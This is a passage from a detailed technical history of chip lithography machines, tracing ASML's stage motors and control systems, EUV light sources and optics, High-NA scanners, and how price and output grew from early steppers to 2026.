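Rob Munnig Schmidt, who had designed the control system for Natlab's hydraulic motors, wanted to replace them with electric motors that would fit in the same space. He was an audio enthusiast and started from the loudspeaker, whose voice coil works like those in GCA's fine stage. A voice coil can move only a short distance before it leaves the magnetic field, so he lined up a row of coils along a rail and put permanent magnets on the carriage.

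The first version failed in 1980. The coils had iron cores, which attract magnets even when no current flows, and Munnig Schmidt had not allowed for this. He also found that he had to control each coil separately. The magnets alternate between north and south, so a current that pushes the carriage forward at one point pushes it backward a little further on.

The standard remedy is to divide the current between coils according to the carriage's position, x. Suppose the magnet pattern repeats after a distance p, and two coils sit a quarter of p apart. Their forces are

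force 1 = k × I₁ × sin(2πx/p)

force 2 = k × I₂ × cos(2πx/p)

where k is a constant of the motor. If the controller sets I₁ to I × sin(2πx/p) and I₂ to I × cos(2πx/p), the total force is k × I × (sin² + cos²), which is simply k × I. The push is then the same everywhere along the rail. Munnig Schmidt's motor worked on this principle, with pairs of amplifiers that faded gradually from one coil to the next.

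The controller therefore uses each position reading both to divide the current between the coils and to set the amount of current, which depends on the distance from the target.

In an H-shaped stage, two parallel motors carry the ends of a crossbeam, and a third moves the wafer holder along it. If the parallel motors are 500 mm apart and one gets 1 µm ahead of the other, the crossbeam turns by two millionths of a radian, which puts one edge of a 100 mm wafer 0.2 µm out of line with the opposite edge. Three interferometer beams can detect this. One measures the holder's position along the crossbeam, and the other two measure its position in the perpendicular direction at separate points, so the difference between their readings gives the rotation. The controller converts the errors in position and rotation into a force for each motor.

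Klaassen took over the project when Munnig Schmidt moved to another division. Accelerating the stage proved easy, and only the interferometer limited its speed. A stage moving at 0.5 m/s shifts the frequency of reflected red laser light by about 1.6 megahertz. The interferometer loses count when this shift cancels the difference between the laser's two frequencies. In instruments of the period, that difference was not much larger than 1.6 megahertz.

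Getting the stage to stop cleanly was harder. Klaassen and Henk Bartelings, who helped with the control electronics, sometimes spent half a day turning volume dials before it worked. After weeks of this the stage met its specification, but Klaassen described it in a journal entry as "a cobbled-together mess that barely gets the job done". Each machine needs its own dial settings, and someone has to find them again if a component ages or a technician replaces a circuit board. Digital control stores these settings as numbers, which engineers can copy and recalculate.

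### From dials to calculated settings

Philips and ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, moved the stepper business into a joint venture, ASML, in 1984. TechInsights' *ASML* traces the company's PAS 2500 of 1986 back through the PAS 2000 to the second Silicon Repeater. The PAS 2500 and the later PAS 5500 kept the H-shaped stage but used linear motors instead of hydraulics. Hofman's *Three decades of PAS 5500* (2021) reports that ASML shipped the first PAS 5500 to IBM in May 1991 and that a later model, the 5500/275, reached 100 wafers an hour. Ruijl's *Advancing Precision* (2025) describes H-shaped stages with linear motors and air bearings as accurate to less than a micrometre.

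As the stages improved, engineers had to correct smaller errors, and more of them. The slides *Holistic lithography and metrology's importance in driving patterning fidelity* (van den Brink, 2016) show how they did this. In 1979 they set up a stepper by reading printed vernier scales and adjusting it by hand. By 1982 they had an eight-parameter mathematical model of overlay error, covering errors such as shift, rotation and magnification. In 1988 an automatic procedure set 25 parameters, and in 1993 an automatic procedure for matching eight machines to one another set 99. Matching matters because a factory may print one layer of a chip on one machine and the next on another.

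A person cannot adjust this many settings by hand, because most of them affect one another. GCA's operators already had to go back and forth between three knobs to align a reticle. With 25 parameters, it is far easier to print a test wafer, measure the errors at many points, and have a computer find the settings that best fit all the measurements. According to Van den Brink's slides, the number of corrections available to users grew by about four orders of magnitude, while overlay error fell by about three.

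### Scanning at a 4:1 ratio

A stepper's stage has to be accurate only while it stands still, but a scanner's mask and wafer stages both have to be accurate while moving at full speed. With a 4:1 lens, the mask has to move at exactly 2 m/s when the wafer moves at 0.5 m/s.

Muller's 1999 overlay budget allowed 2.5 nm for errors in following this motion, including 2 nm for the wafer stage and 1 nm for the mask stage. At 0.5 m/s, the wafer moves 2.5 nm in 5 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 metres. If the mask runs 5 nanoseconds late, it is 10 nm out of place, which the lens reduces to 2.5 nm on the wafer.

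Even a constant delay in the position readings misaligns neighbouring fields, because scanners usually expose them in opposite directions to avoid empty return trips. A delay of 5 nanoseconds shifts one field forward and the next one back, leaving a 5 nm error between them. The electronics therefore have to time the readings of both stages to within nanoseconds, even though they take readings much less often.

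Each point on the wafer is exposed for as long as it takes to cross the slit of light. With a slit 8 mm wide, that is 16 milliseconds, or 320 readings at 20,000 a second. The average error over this time shifts the printed feature, and the variation around the average blurs it. Engineers have to control both, because overlay depends mainly on the average and sharpness mainly on the variation.

ASML's scanners divide the movement between two sets of motors, as GCA's stage had done. According to Design News' *A Speedy Machine for Wafer Makers*, the long-stroke motors travel up to a metre but cannot reach nanometre accuracy. The short-stroke motors, which have a range of millimetres, make the final correction. They are voice coils, also called Lorentz actuators, and push without touching the part they move. GCA's fine stage hung from springs, whereas ASML's has no stiff connection to the stage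 underneath.

Ruijl explains that the force of a Lorentz actuator depends only on its current, so vibration in the coarse stage barely reaches the wafer. A piezoelectric actuator, by contrast, is a stiff solid and transmits vibration in both directions. For the same reason, designers use two frames, one to take the forces of the motors and another to hold the lens and position sensors.

Accelerating an 86 kg stage at 5 g takes about 4,200 newtons, and the motors push back on the machine with equal force. Scanners direct this reaction force into a balance mass, a heavy block that is free to slide. If the block weighs ten times as much as the stage, it recoils a tenth as far, and little of the force reaches the frame. According to Design News, this also protects other machines on the factory floor. The review *Motion control of wafer scanners in lithography systems* lists what must then be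 coordinated: the wafer stage with the mask stage, the long-stroke motors with the short-stroke motors, and the long-stroke motors with the balance mass.

### Why the controller has to predict

At 0.5 m/s and 20,000 readings a second, the stage moves 25 µm between readings. This is 10,000 times the 2.5 nm allowance, but most of the movement is easy to predict, because at constant speed the stage's last position and speed give its next position. Only an unplanned acceleration causes an error, which grows as ½ × acceleration × time².

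An unplanned acceleration of 2 m/s² would make the stage drift by 2.5 nm in the 50 microseconds between readings. But a feedback loop can't correct an error in a single cycle, because reacting that sharply would make the stage oscillate. If the correction takes a millisecond to have an effect, an unplanned acceleration of only 0.005 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of 5 g, would cause the same drift. The motors therefore have to apply almost exactly the right force before the sensors detect any error.

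Feedforward supplies this force. In its simplest form, the controller multiplies the planned acceleration by the stage's mass and sends the motors the matching current. Feedback then corrects the remaining error. In current wafer stages, feedforward forces account for more than 99 per cent of performance, according to earlier work cited in *On feedforward control of piezoelectric dual-stage actuator systems* (Bosman Barros, Butler and colleagues). *Adaptive Feedforward for a Wafer Stage in a Lithographic Tool* (Butler, 2013) likewise finds that feedforward largely determines the stage's accuracy and how long it takes to settle after accelerating.

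Bosman Barros and colleagues simulate a stage with a total mass of 86 kg, a top speed of 1 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 100 m/s². Full acceleration takes a force of 8,600 newtons. If the controller's value for the mass is wrong by 1 per cent, the acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s² at full acceleration, and the stage drifts by 500 nm within a millisecond.

Even when the mass is known exactly, the stage's slight elasticity causes position errors. The simulated design uses a piezoelectric fine actuator, which the researchers consider a strong candidate for future machines despite the stiff coupling that Ruijl warns about. When the motor pushes, the actuator and its mounting compress. With the simulated masses and stiffnesses, the wafer lags 6 to 7 µm behind its planned position at full acceleration and oscillates when the acceleration changes.

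In principle, the controller could calculate the exact force needed to cancel this compression. This eliminates the error in simulation, but the long-stroke motor's force would have to jump instantly by 63,200 newtons, which no real motor can do. The researchers instead divide the work between the two actuators and let the wafer table deviate from its path in a planned way at certain moments. This is acceptable because the machine exposes the wafer only while the stage moves at constant speed.

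The planned motion also has to be smooth. Reaching 1 m/s at 100 m/s² would take 10 milliseconds if the acceleration could start and stop instantly. The simulation limits how quickly the acceleration changes and how quickly that rate of change varies, which extends this time to 16 milliseconds. The slower start causes less vibration, so the stage may be ready to expose sooner.

### Two tables, water and levitation

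ASML introduced its two-table scanner, the Twinscan, in 2000. It measures a wafer on one table while exposing another wafer on the other, so measuring does not reduce throughput as long as it takes no longer than exposing.

The arrangement brought back a problem that Philips had avoided by aligning through the lens. The machine measures the wafer in one place and exposes it in another, much as GCA's operators had done with microscopes beside the lens. Moving the table a known distance would not be accurate enough, so the machine measures the wafer relative to reference marks on the table. Once the table is under the lens, the machine only needs to locate the marks again to calculate where every field lies. This works as long as the wafer doesn't slip or change temperature on the way. Both tables also accelerate at the same time, so the control system has to keep the movements of one from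 disturbing the other.

Immersion lithography added water between the lens and the wafer. The lens stands still while the wafer moves underneath, and a ring-shaped head around the bottom of the lens feeds purified water into the gap and sucks it out at the edges. The wafer drags the water along, and if it moves too fast, the edge of the water breaks up and leaves droplets that can dry into defects. Bubbles are another risk because they scatter the light. The head has to hold the water in place without pushing unevenly on the wafer, and something has to keep the gap under the lens closed when the wafer tables change places.

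Evaporation also cools the wafer. A milligram of evaporating water removes about 2.4 joules, enough to cool a whole 300 mm wafer by nearly 0.03 °C. An unrestrained wafer would then shrink by about 20 nm across its diameter. The table restrains the wafer and reduces the shrinkage, but immersion machines still need careful temperature control to limit it.

ASML also changed the position sensors in its immersion machines from interferometers to grid encoders. An interferometer beam may cross 300 mm of air, and warming that air by a hundredth of a degree changes the reading by almost 3 nm. A grid encoder reads its position from a plate patterned with fine lines, and its light crosses only a short gap. Over 15 mm of air, the same warming changes the reading by about 0.14 nm. *Precision Nanometrology*, a review, credits these encoders with a key part in the performance of the NXT:1950i, which achieved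 an overlay of 2.5 nm at 175 wafers an hour.

The NXT machines, which ASML launched in 2008, also introduced magnetic levitation. Their planar motor uses a flat array of magnets and a set of coils to hold the stage up while pushing it in both horizontal directions. The controller divides the current between the coils according to position, as in a linear motor, but must control more directions at once. Removing the need for a crossbeam and using lighter materials allowed accelerations of up to 5 g.

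Levitation makes the control system do more of the mechanical work. In an H-shaped stage, the bearings maintain the stage's height and keep it from tilting, even without active control. A levitated stage has no such support, so the controller has to regulate its height and tilt continuously. Cables and cooling hoses still pull on the stage. An ASML engineer told Control Design that his team handled such disturbances by adding to the control software or, if they found them early in a project, by changing the hardware.

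### Learning from earlier errors

Scanners repeat the same few movements thousands of times, so some of their errors repeat as well. With iterative learning control, the controller records the error during one pass and adjusts the motor commands for the next.

The controller needs only a rough model of how the stage responds. *Sparse Iterative Learning Control with Application to a Wafer Stage* (2017) tests learning methods on a simulated stage with a metre of travel, and deliberately gives them a model whose response is only 0.7 times the true one. In the simplest form of learning, such a model makes each correction 43 per cent too large, so each pass leaves an error 43 per cent as large as the previous one, in the opposite direction. After five passes, about 1.4 per cent of the original error is left.

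A stored correction of this kind works only for the movement on which the controller learned it, and a chip with a different field size needs a different movement. In *Data-Based Feed-Forward Control in MIMO Motion Systems*, Baggen, Heertjes and Kamidi therefore used measured errors to tune the feedforward formula itself. On a real wafer stage, their method shortened settling and reduced how much a force in one direction disturbed the others. The improvement also carried over to movements not used in the tuning.

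Levitated stages especially need such methods because their motors are hard to model exactly. *Learning-based feedforward augmentation for steady state rejection of residual dynamics* (2021) reports that feedforward based on physics alone did not position a levitated planar motor accurately enough. The researchers kept the physical model, added a learned term for the force it did not predict, and tested the combination on a real motor. Neither the model nor the learned term can predict disturbances that differ on every pass, such as air currents, so the feedback loop still has to correct for these after the sensors detect them.

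## How does an extreme-ultraviolet machine make and steer its light?

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin at least 50,000 times a second, and guides the light to the wafer with mirrors in a vacuum. Its levitated stages and control loops resemble those of an immersion scanner, but engineers had to develop the light source and the optics from scratch. The mirrors absorb about 98 per cent of the light. EUV reached chip factories more than a decade late, mainly because it was hard to build a source bright enough to make up for this loss.

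### Why the light needs a vacuum and mirrors

A photon, the smallest unit of light, has an energy in electronvolts of about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. A photon from a 193 nm laser has 6.4 electronvolts and passes through suitable glass. At 13.5 nm, a photon has 92 electronvolts, enough to knock an electron out of an atom of any element, so every material absorbs it, and a lens would block the light instead of focusing it. *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000) points out that even air is opaque at this wavelength.

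The vacuum changes the rest of the machine too. In a vacuum, suction cannot hold the wafer and the stage cannot float on air, so EUV machines grip the wafer with static electricity and levitate the stage magnetically. Plastics, glues and photoresist give off vapours, which EUV light breaks down into carbon that contaminates the mirrors. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, recalls in Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022) that his engineers could therefore use only certain materials and had to clean them in particular ways.

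The mask also has to be a mirror. An absorbing film on its surface carries the circuit pattern, and the bare areas reflect. The light strikes the mask at an angle, about 6 degrees from perpendicular in machines with an NA of 0.33, because otherwise it would reflect straight back along its path. Even tiny defects are serious. A bump 3.4 nm high shortens the light's trip down and back by half a wavelength, so the light reflected from the bump cancels the light reflected from beside it.

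Glass masks have a pellicle, a thin transparent film that keeps dust far enough from the pattern to be out of focus. Diefendorff wrote that traditional pellicles would absorb too much EUV light. Suppliers have since developed much thinner ones, and *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) lists three companies that make them.

### How the mirrors reflect

A single surface reflects almost none of the EUV light that hits it head-on. At a boundary between molybdenum and silicon, the reflected wave is about 4 per cent as high as the incoming one. Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the boundary reflects less than 0.2 per cent of the light.

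EUV mirrors stack many of these boundaries so that their reflections reinforce one another. Each pair of layers, one of molybdenum and one of silicon, is half a wavelength thick, or about 6.75 nm. Light that reflects from the next pair down travels an extra 6.75 nm in and 6.75 nm out, so it emerges one wavelength behind the light from above and their crests line up. Two equal waves in step combine into one that is twice as high and four times as bright. The Engineering Test Stand, a prototype that three American national laboratories were completing in 2000, used 40 pairs to reach a reflectivity of 70 per cent. More pairs would have added little, because hardly any light gets that deep.

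The waves line up when

2 × d × cos θ = λ

where d is the thickness of a pair and θ is the angle between the light and a line perpendicular to the mirror. If d is 1 per cent too large, the mirror works best at 13.6 nm instead of 13.5. That is an error of only 0.07 nm, less than the width of an atom, but a series of mirrors that peak at different wavelengths passes much less light than a matched set. The laboratories therefore planned to coat all the test stand's mirrors together in one large chamber. The angle matters for the same reason, so designers keep the light close to head-on.

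The surface under the coating has to be just as exact. The test stand's four imaging mirrors together had to keep distortion of the light wave within a fourteenth of a wavelength, about 1 nm, and the laboratories aimed for an error of 0.25 nm on each. Roughness also scatters light across the image, in inverse proportion to the square of the wavelength, so the same roughness scatters about 200 times as much light at 13.5 nm as at 193 nm. Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, works to a maximum error of 0.5 nm, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019).

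### What eleven reflections cost

On its way from the source to the wafer, the light reflects about eleven times: from the mirrors that shape the beam, from the mask, and from the six mirrors that form the image. If each reflection keeps 70 per cent, the fraction left at the end is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, count ten reflections at 67 per cent and get the same result.

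Because the losses multiply, raising the reflectivity of every surface from 67 to 70 per cent would deliver about 60 per cent more light after eleven reflections. Adding two mirrors halves the light, but designers still moved from the test stand's four imaging mirrors to six because six allow a much larger aperture.

The real loss is greater than the calculated one. Fomenkov and colleagues estimate that a scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour needs 200 W from its source to deliver about 0.55 W, or 0.3 per cent, to the wafer. Among other losses, some light misses the slit, and a series of mirrors passes a narrower band of wavelengths than a single mirror does.

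| Point in the chain | Power |
|---|---|
| Electricity supply | about 1 MW |
| Laser light | more than 20 kW |
| EUV light entering the scanner | 200 W |
| EUV light at the wafer | about 0.55 W |

With the electricity figure from Laser Focus World, about one part in two million of the power reaches the wafer as useful light.

### From tin droplet to flash

The machine gets its 13.5 nm light from very hot tin, because no lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at that wavelength. In the source, pressurised gas forces molten tin through a nozzle. The jet breaks up into about 5 million drops a second. These merge in flight, roughly a hundred at a time, into 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 µm across.

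A first laser pulse, the pre-pulse, then hits each droplet for about 10 nanoseconds. The main laser's beam is much wider than a droplet, so without the pre-pulse most of the beam's energy would miss. The pre-pulse turns a little tin at the surface into plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma expands and pushes on the liquid. *Laser-induced droplet deformation* (2025) models this push as nearly instantaneous. In the simulations in *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (2026), the droplet hardly changes shape during the pulse, then flattens into a thin sheet over about a microsecond.

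A carbon dioxide laser fires the main pulse, which vaporises the tin and heats it to 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The tin ions give off light with a wavelength of around 13.5 nm. The laser, built by the German company Trumpf, is so large that it stands on the floor below. Mirrors bring its beam up through the floor and a hole in the middle of the collector.

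The collector is a bowl-shaped mirror with a molybdenum-silicon coating. It forms part of an ellipsoid, a surface with two focal points that reflects all light from one to the other. The tin explodes at one focal point, and the light converges at the other, in a small opening that leads into the scanner. The collector of the NXE:3100, ASML's first EUV model for chip makers, caught light leaving the tin in 44 per cent of all directions.

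About 5 per cent of the laser's energy becomes usable EUV light. A 20 kW laser therefore yields about 1,000 W, and losses at the collector and in the surrounding gas bring this down to around 200 W.

### Hitting 50,000 droplets a second

Droplets that move at 75 m/s and arrive at a rate of 50,000 a second are 1.5 mm apart, and the source has 20 microseconds for each. A droplet travels its own diameter in 0.4 microseconds, so a pulse mistimed by that much misses it completely. To hit the droplet within 2 µm of the right spot, the laser must fire within 27 nanoseconds of the right moment.

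The controller therefore has to detect each droplet early and predict when it will arrive. If a sensor detects the droplet 3 mm before the firing point, the controller has 40 microseconds to act, but to predict the position to within 2 µm it must measure the droplet's speed to one part in 1,500. This is only practical if the droplets are nearly identical. Fomenkov and colleagues report that droplet generators keep them within 2 µm of their intended positions, both along the stream and across it.

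The two laser pulses must also be aimed at different points. If the main pulse follows 2 microseconds after the pre-pulse, the tin has moved another 150 µm downstream, five times the droplet's original diameter, and the pre-pulse has also pushed it away from the laser. Sensors measure how well the laser and the tin line up, but a correction based on one shot can only improve later shots.

Each explosion disturbs the next droplet, which is 1.5 mm away. Flying tin and radiation can deform it or knock it off course. More powerful explosions need wider gaps between droplets, so the droplets must move faster and the generator needs higher gas pressure.

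Missed droplets matter because the source must add no more than about 0.5 per cent to the error in the wafer's dose. If a point on the wafer is in the slit for 5 milliseconds, it receives light from 250 droplets, and a single miss removes 0.4 per cent of the dose. The source therefore keeps power in reserve to make up for weak or missing pulses. In the sources of 2011, this reserve was close to 45 per cent.

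In those early sources, a mirror stood at one end of the laser's amplifiers, and the droplet acted as the mirror at the other end. Light could build up only while a droplet crossed the beam, so every pulse came at the right time without any need to track droplets. But engineers could not control the shape of the pulse, and only 0.8 per cent of its energy became EUV light. They replaced this arrangement with a laser with a separate trigger, which needs detectors and fast control electronics but lets them shape the pulses and add a pre-pulse.

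### Keeping tin off the collector

The source uses 50,000 droplets of tin a second, or about 18 grams an hour, in front of a collector mirror that would be darkened by a film of tin only a few nanometres thick. The mirror faces upward, so tin can also drip onto it from the walls.

Hydrogen at low pressure does most of the cleaning. It slows the fast tin ions before they can damage the coating, and it carries heat away from the plasma. The heat and radiation also split some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror:

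Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that the pumps can remove. Some of it breaks down on the way out and leaves tin on other surfaces, so the gas has to flow fast. Hydrogen also absorbs EUV light, and Fomenkov and colleagues put the acceptable loss at 20 to 30 per cent.

By 2017 collectors had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, or about 560 hours of continuous firing. The industry's early target for critical parts was 30,000 hours. ASML also made repairs easier. In 2019 a visitor from EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, saw the new NXE:3400C at ASML's factory and described the droplet generator as a major cause of downtime. Technicians could refill the new machine with solid tin bars without breaking the vacuum. They could also reach the collector through new doors, whereas on earlier models they had to take apart a large part of the machine.

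### From the first images to volume production

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began considering extreme-ultraviolet lithography in 1984 and presented his first images in 1986. According to VerWey, Kinoshita's audience seemed unwilling to believe he had made them by bending X-rays. In the same year, Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the American government. The reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 µm.

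The government later funded the work, but stopped in the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a company, EUV LLC, which paid three national laboratories $250 million to continue. At the time, SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked EUV last of five candidate technologies according to Diefendorff, and fourth according to VerWey. The others used X-rays, electrons or ions. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999.

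The laboratories announced the Engineering Test Stand in May 2000 and planned to print a full wafer with it in 2001. Its laser fired 6,000 times a second at a jet of xenon gas. Xenon had replaced a solid gold target and cut debris by a factor of 100,000, although the plasma still eroded the nozzle. But the 1,700 W laser produced only about 10 W of EUV light, an efficiency of 0.6 per cent. Tin later achieved roughly eight times that efficiency, and developers accepted its contamination in return for the extra light.

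They also gave up on other kinds of source. Diefendorff thought the most promising was an electrical discharge, which heats the fuel with a current instead of a laser. It was still the favourite in the early 2000s, but laser sources proved easier to scale up.

Free-electron lasers, which make light by sending electrons from an accelerator past rows of magnets, could supply kilowatts. ASML and others studied them after 2013. Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law*, explains that one accelerator would have had to serve many scanners to justify its cost. A fault in the accelerator would have stopped them all, and chip makers considered this too risky. Hosler argues that the idea is now practical.

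ASML shipped its first two demonstration machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The machine in New York produced the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. ASML delivered an NXE:3100, the next model, to Samsung in 2010. Most of the light-source powers below come from ASML and from Fomenkov and colleagues.

| Year | Source | EUV power |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Engineering Test Stand | about 2.7 W after collection |
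| 2010 | First NXE:3100 | 1 W |
| 2011 | NXE:3100 at customers | up to 10 W |
| 2013 | Development source with pre-pulse | 50 W |
| 2014 | First NXE:3300 | over 40 W, later 100 W |
| 2016 | Modified NXE:3300B, in a one-hour test | 210 W |
| 2018 | Source for volume production | 250 W |
| 2022 | Prototype | 500 W |
| 2025 | Laboratory demonstration | 1,000 W |

Fomenkov and colleagues count only power that a source can hold for an hour while keeping the dose steady, so their figures may not be comparable with other claims. For example, Cymer, the San Diego company that developed the tin source and later became part of ASML, was already promoting a 30 W source in 2007, but Laser Focus World calls it rather unstable.

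Between 2011 and 2016 the power of the extreme-ultraviolet light rose about 21 times. The laser power reaching the tin grew from 8 kW to more than 20 kW, a factor of at least 2.5. Changes to the shape of the tin and of the laser pulse contributed more, raising the share of laser power converted to extreme-ultraviolet light from 0.8 to 5 per cent, a factor of about 6. Most of the remaining increase probably came from holding less power in reserve.

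Nearly all forecasts of EUV's arrival were wrong. In 2000 the national laboratories expected production machines by late 2005, at about $15 million each, but by 2010 even a pre-production machine cost $120 million. Intel's 2003 roadmap showed EUV in use in 2009, and Benschop had once predicted volume production in 2006. Volume production began in 2019, the year Samsung released the first phone with an EUV-made chip. Sceptics were also wrong; one keynote speaker said in 2005 that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

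Benschop recalls that ASML had expected the optics to be the biggest challenge. Zeiss solved that problem fairly early, but the light source then delayed the machine for years. Chip makers could wait because they kept finding ways to print finer patterns with DUV light, though these required many more steps. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

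### The machines of 2026

ASML now sells two families of EUV machine. The NXE family prints the finest layers of most advanced chips. The High-NA family, called EXE, can fit 2.9 times as many transistors into the same area with a single exposure, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*.

| Model | NA | Resolution | Rated wafers an hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | 13 nm | over 220 | 30 |
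| EXE:5000 | 0.55 | 8 nm | 110 | 50 |
| EXE:5200B | 0.55 | 8 nm | 175 | 50 |

The NXE:3800E takes its more powerful wafer stages from the High-NA design. Van Gerven, in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, attributes its higher throughput to these stages and a more efficient source. The previous model processed 160 wafers an hour, but ASML (2023) had already demonstrated 185 on it, so part of the gain came before the new machine.

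High-NA optics widen the cone of light at the mask, which can make the incoming and reflected beams overlap. With a fourfold reduction, the NA at the mask is a quarter of the NA at the wafer. For a wafer NA of 0.33, the cone extends 4.7 degrees to each side of its axis, so a 6-degree slant keeps the two beams apart. For an NA of 0.55, it would extend 7.9 degrees, and the beams would overlap. A steeper slant would make the absorbing pattern cast longer shadows and weaken the mirror coating's reflection. Zeiss's design instead reduces the pattern eightfold in one direction, which narrows the cone in that direction to 3.9 degrees.

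High-NA machines expose only half the usual field because they shrink the mask pattern eightfold, instead of fourfold, along the field's longer side. A full field measures 26 by 33 mm, so at fourfold reduction its longer side takes up 132 mm of the mask. At eightfold reduction, the same 132 mm covers only 16.5 mm of the wafer. Standard masks are 6 inches (152 mm) across and have no room for a longer pattern. Chip makers must either fit each chip into half a field or join two exposures precisely, which is called stitching.

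A mask 12 inches long would restore the full field. In September 2026, ASML and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC launched a plan to have a pilot line for such masks by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that switching to these masks could raise the machines' output by 40 per cent.

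High-NA has just entered volume production. In July 2026 Intel was using it for certain layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has also qualified those layers on NXE machines, with matching yields, so the result shows that High-NA works in a factory but doesn't yet show that chips need it. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030.

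Ten High-NA machines were running at four customers by September 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. In July they were available 84 per cent of the time, and ASML was aiming for 90 per cent by the end of the year. The EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, below its rated 175, but van Gerven reports that it met its specifications, so the tests may have used a higher dose than the rating assumes.

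Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that the decision to adopt High-NA now depends more on cost than on the optics. Each machine can cost up to $400 million. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that Intel has found one High-NA exposure can replace three at an NA of 0.33. An NXE:3800E that needs three exposures for a layer finishes about 73 wafers an hour, so even at 135 an hour, a High-NA machine does the work of almost two. For a layer that an NXE machine can print in one exposure, the High-NA machine is slower and more expensive.

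Brighter sources would help both families. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the most powerful source in industrial use produces 600 W and serves High-NA machines. ASML describes its 1,000 W source as a demonstration and expects a commercial version to take some time, although Malik writes that the EXE:5200B already has it. The 1,000 W design raises the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second. It also adds a third laser pulse, which thins out the flattened tin before the main pulse arrives (Tom's Hardware, *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*).

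At 75 m/s, those droplets would be 0.75 mm apart. To restore the 1.5 mm gap, they would have to travel at 150 m/s, faster than the 60 to 120 m/s that Fomenkov and colleagues gave as typical in 2017. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that ASML expects the new source to increase chip output by 50 per cent by 2030.

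## How much more complex have the machines become, and how much of that is electronics?

The leading lithography machine of 2026 costs about 670 times as much as an early stepper, or about 130 times as much after inflation. Its resolution is roughly 150 times finer and its overlay error 500 times smaller. By one estimate, electronics and software make up about a third of the cost. The increase in complexity is harder to measure because the usual measure, the number of parts, depends heavily on who is counting.

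| Machine | Price | Wafers an hour | Overlay | Resolution | Weight | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA 4800, 1978 | $0.6 million | 11 (100 mm) | 350 nm | 1,250 nm | | |
| PAS 5500/275D, 1990s | | 100 | 40 nm | 280 nm | | |
| PAS 5500/1100, 2000 | | over 90 (200 mm) | | 100 nm | | |
| NXT:2050i, 2021 | about €50 million | 295 (300 mm) | 1 nm | 39 nm | | |
| NXE:3600D, 2022 | €150 million | 160 (300 mm) | | 13 nm | over 180 tonnes | about 100,000 |
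| EXE:5200B, 2025 | up to $400 million | 175 (300 mm) | 0.7 nm | 8 nm | over 150 tons | |

*Lithography tool and competitive transition history* gives the first price and throughput for a typical 10:1 stepper of the period, not for the 4800 specifically. NIST's *NanoFab Tool* lists the overlay and resolution of the 275D. ASML (2000) announced the 1100 for the "100 nm" generation of chips. Raaijmakers (2021) reports the overlay and throughput of the NXT:2050i. The price of the NXE:3600D is the one Bloomberg's *Chip Linchpin ASML Joins Carmakers Warning of Vicious Cycle* (2022) gives for that year's EUV machines in general.

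The weights are weaker evidence. The 180 tonnes figure comes from Rossetti's blog post *The Most Insane Machine on Earth*, and the 150 tons figure from The Executive Brief's *ASML ships EUV machines at $400 million each to keep AI fed*. If both are right, the larger, newer machine is lighter than the older one. Perhaps only one figure includes the laser on the floor below.

Staff numbers exist only for whole companies or departments. Control Design reported in 2011 that ASML had 40 to 50 control engineers working on machine design. Spending gives a rough idea of how many people worked on EUV. ASML says it invested more than €6 billion in EUV research and development over 17 years, or about €350 million a year. If an engineer costs €150,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 2,300 engineers, or fewer after subtracting the cost of prototypes.

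Overlay improved about three times as much as resolution did. The permitted overlay error fell from 28 per cent of the finest line on the 4800 to 9 per cent on the EXE:5200B. Most of the gain in resolution came from better lenses and shorter wavelengths. Overlay depends much more on measurement, control and correction, and most of the electronics were added for these tasks.

### Price and output

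The table below gives average yearly growth from an early stepper to three later machines. It assumes American consumer prices rose about fivefold between 1978 and 2026. "Detail" is the wafer area exposed per hour divided by the square of the resolution, a rough measure of how much fine pattern a machine can print.

| Later machine | Price | Price after inflation | Wafer area per hour | Detail per hour |
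|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV scanner, 2015 | 13.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| EUV scanner, 2022 | 13.7% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 37% |
| High-NA scanner, 2026 | 14.5% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

Until 2015, output grew faster than price even without correcting for inflation. A 2015 DUV scanner cost $50 to $60 million and exposed 200 wafers an hour, which was about 90 times the price of the early stepper for 164 times the area per hour. This trend ended with EUV. A High-NA machine costs nearly five times as much as the stepper did for each square centimetre it can expose in an hour, or about the same after inflation. The reasons to buy one are its finer detail and the extra exposures that this saves.

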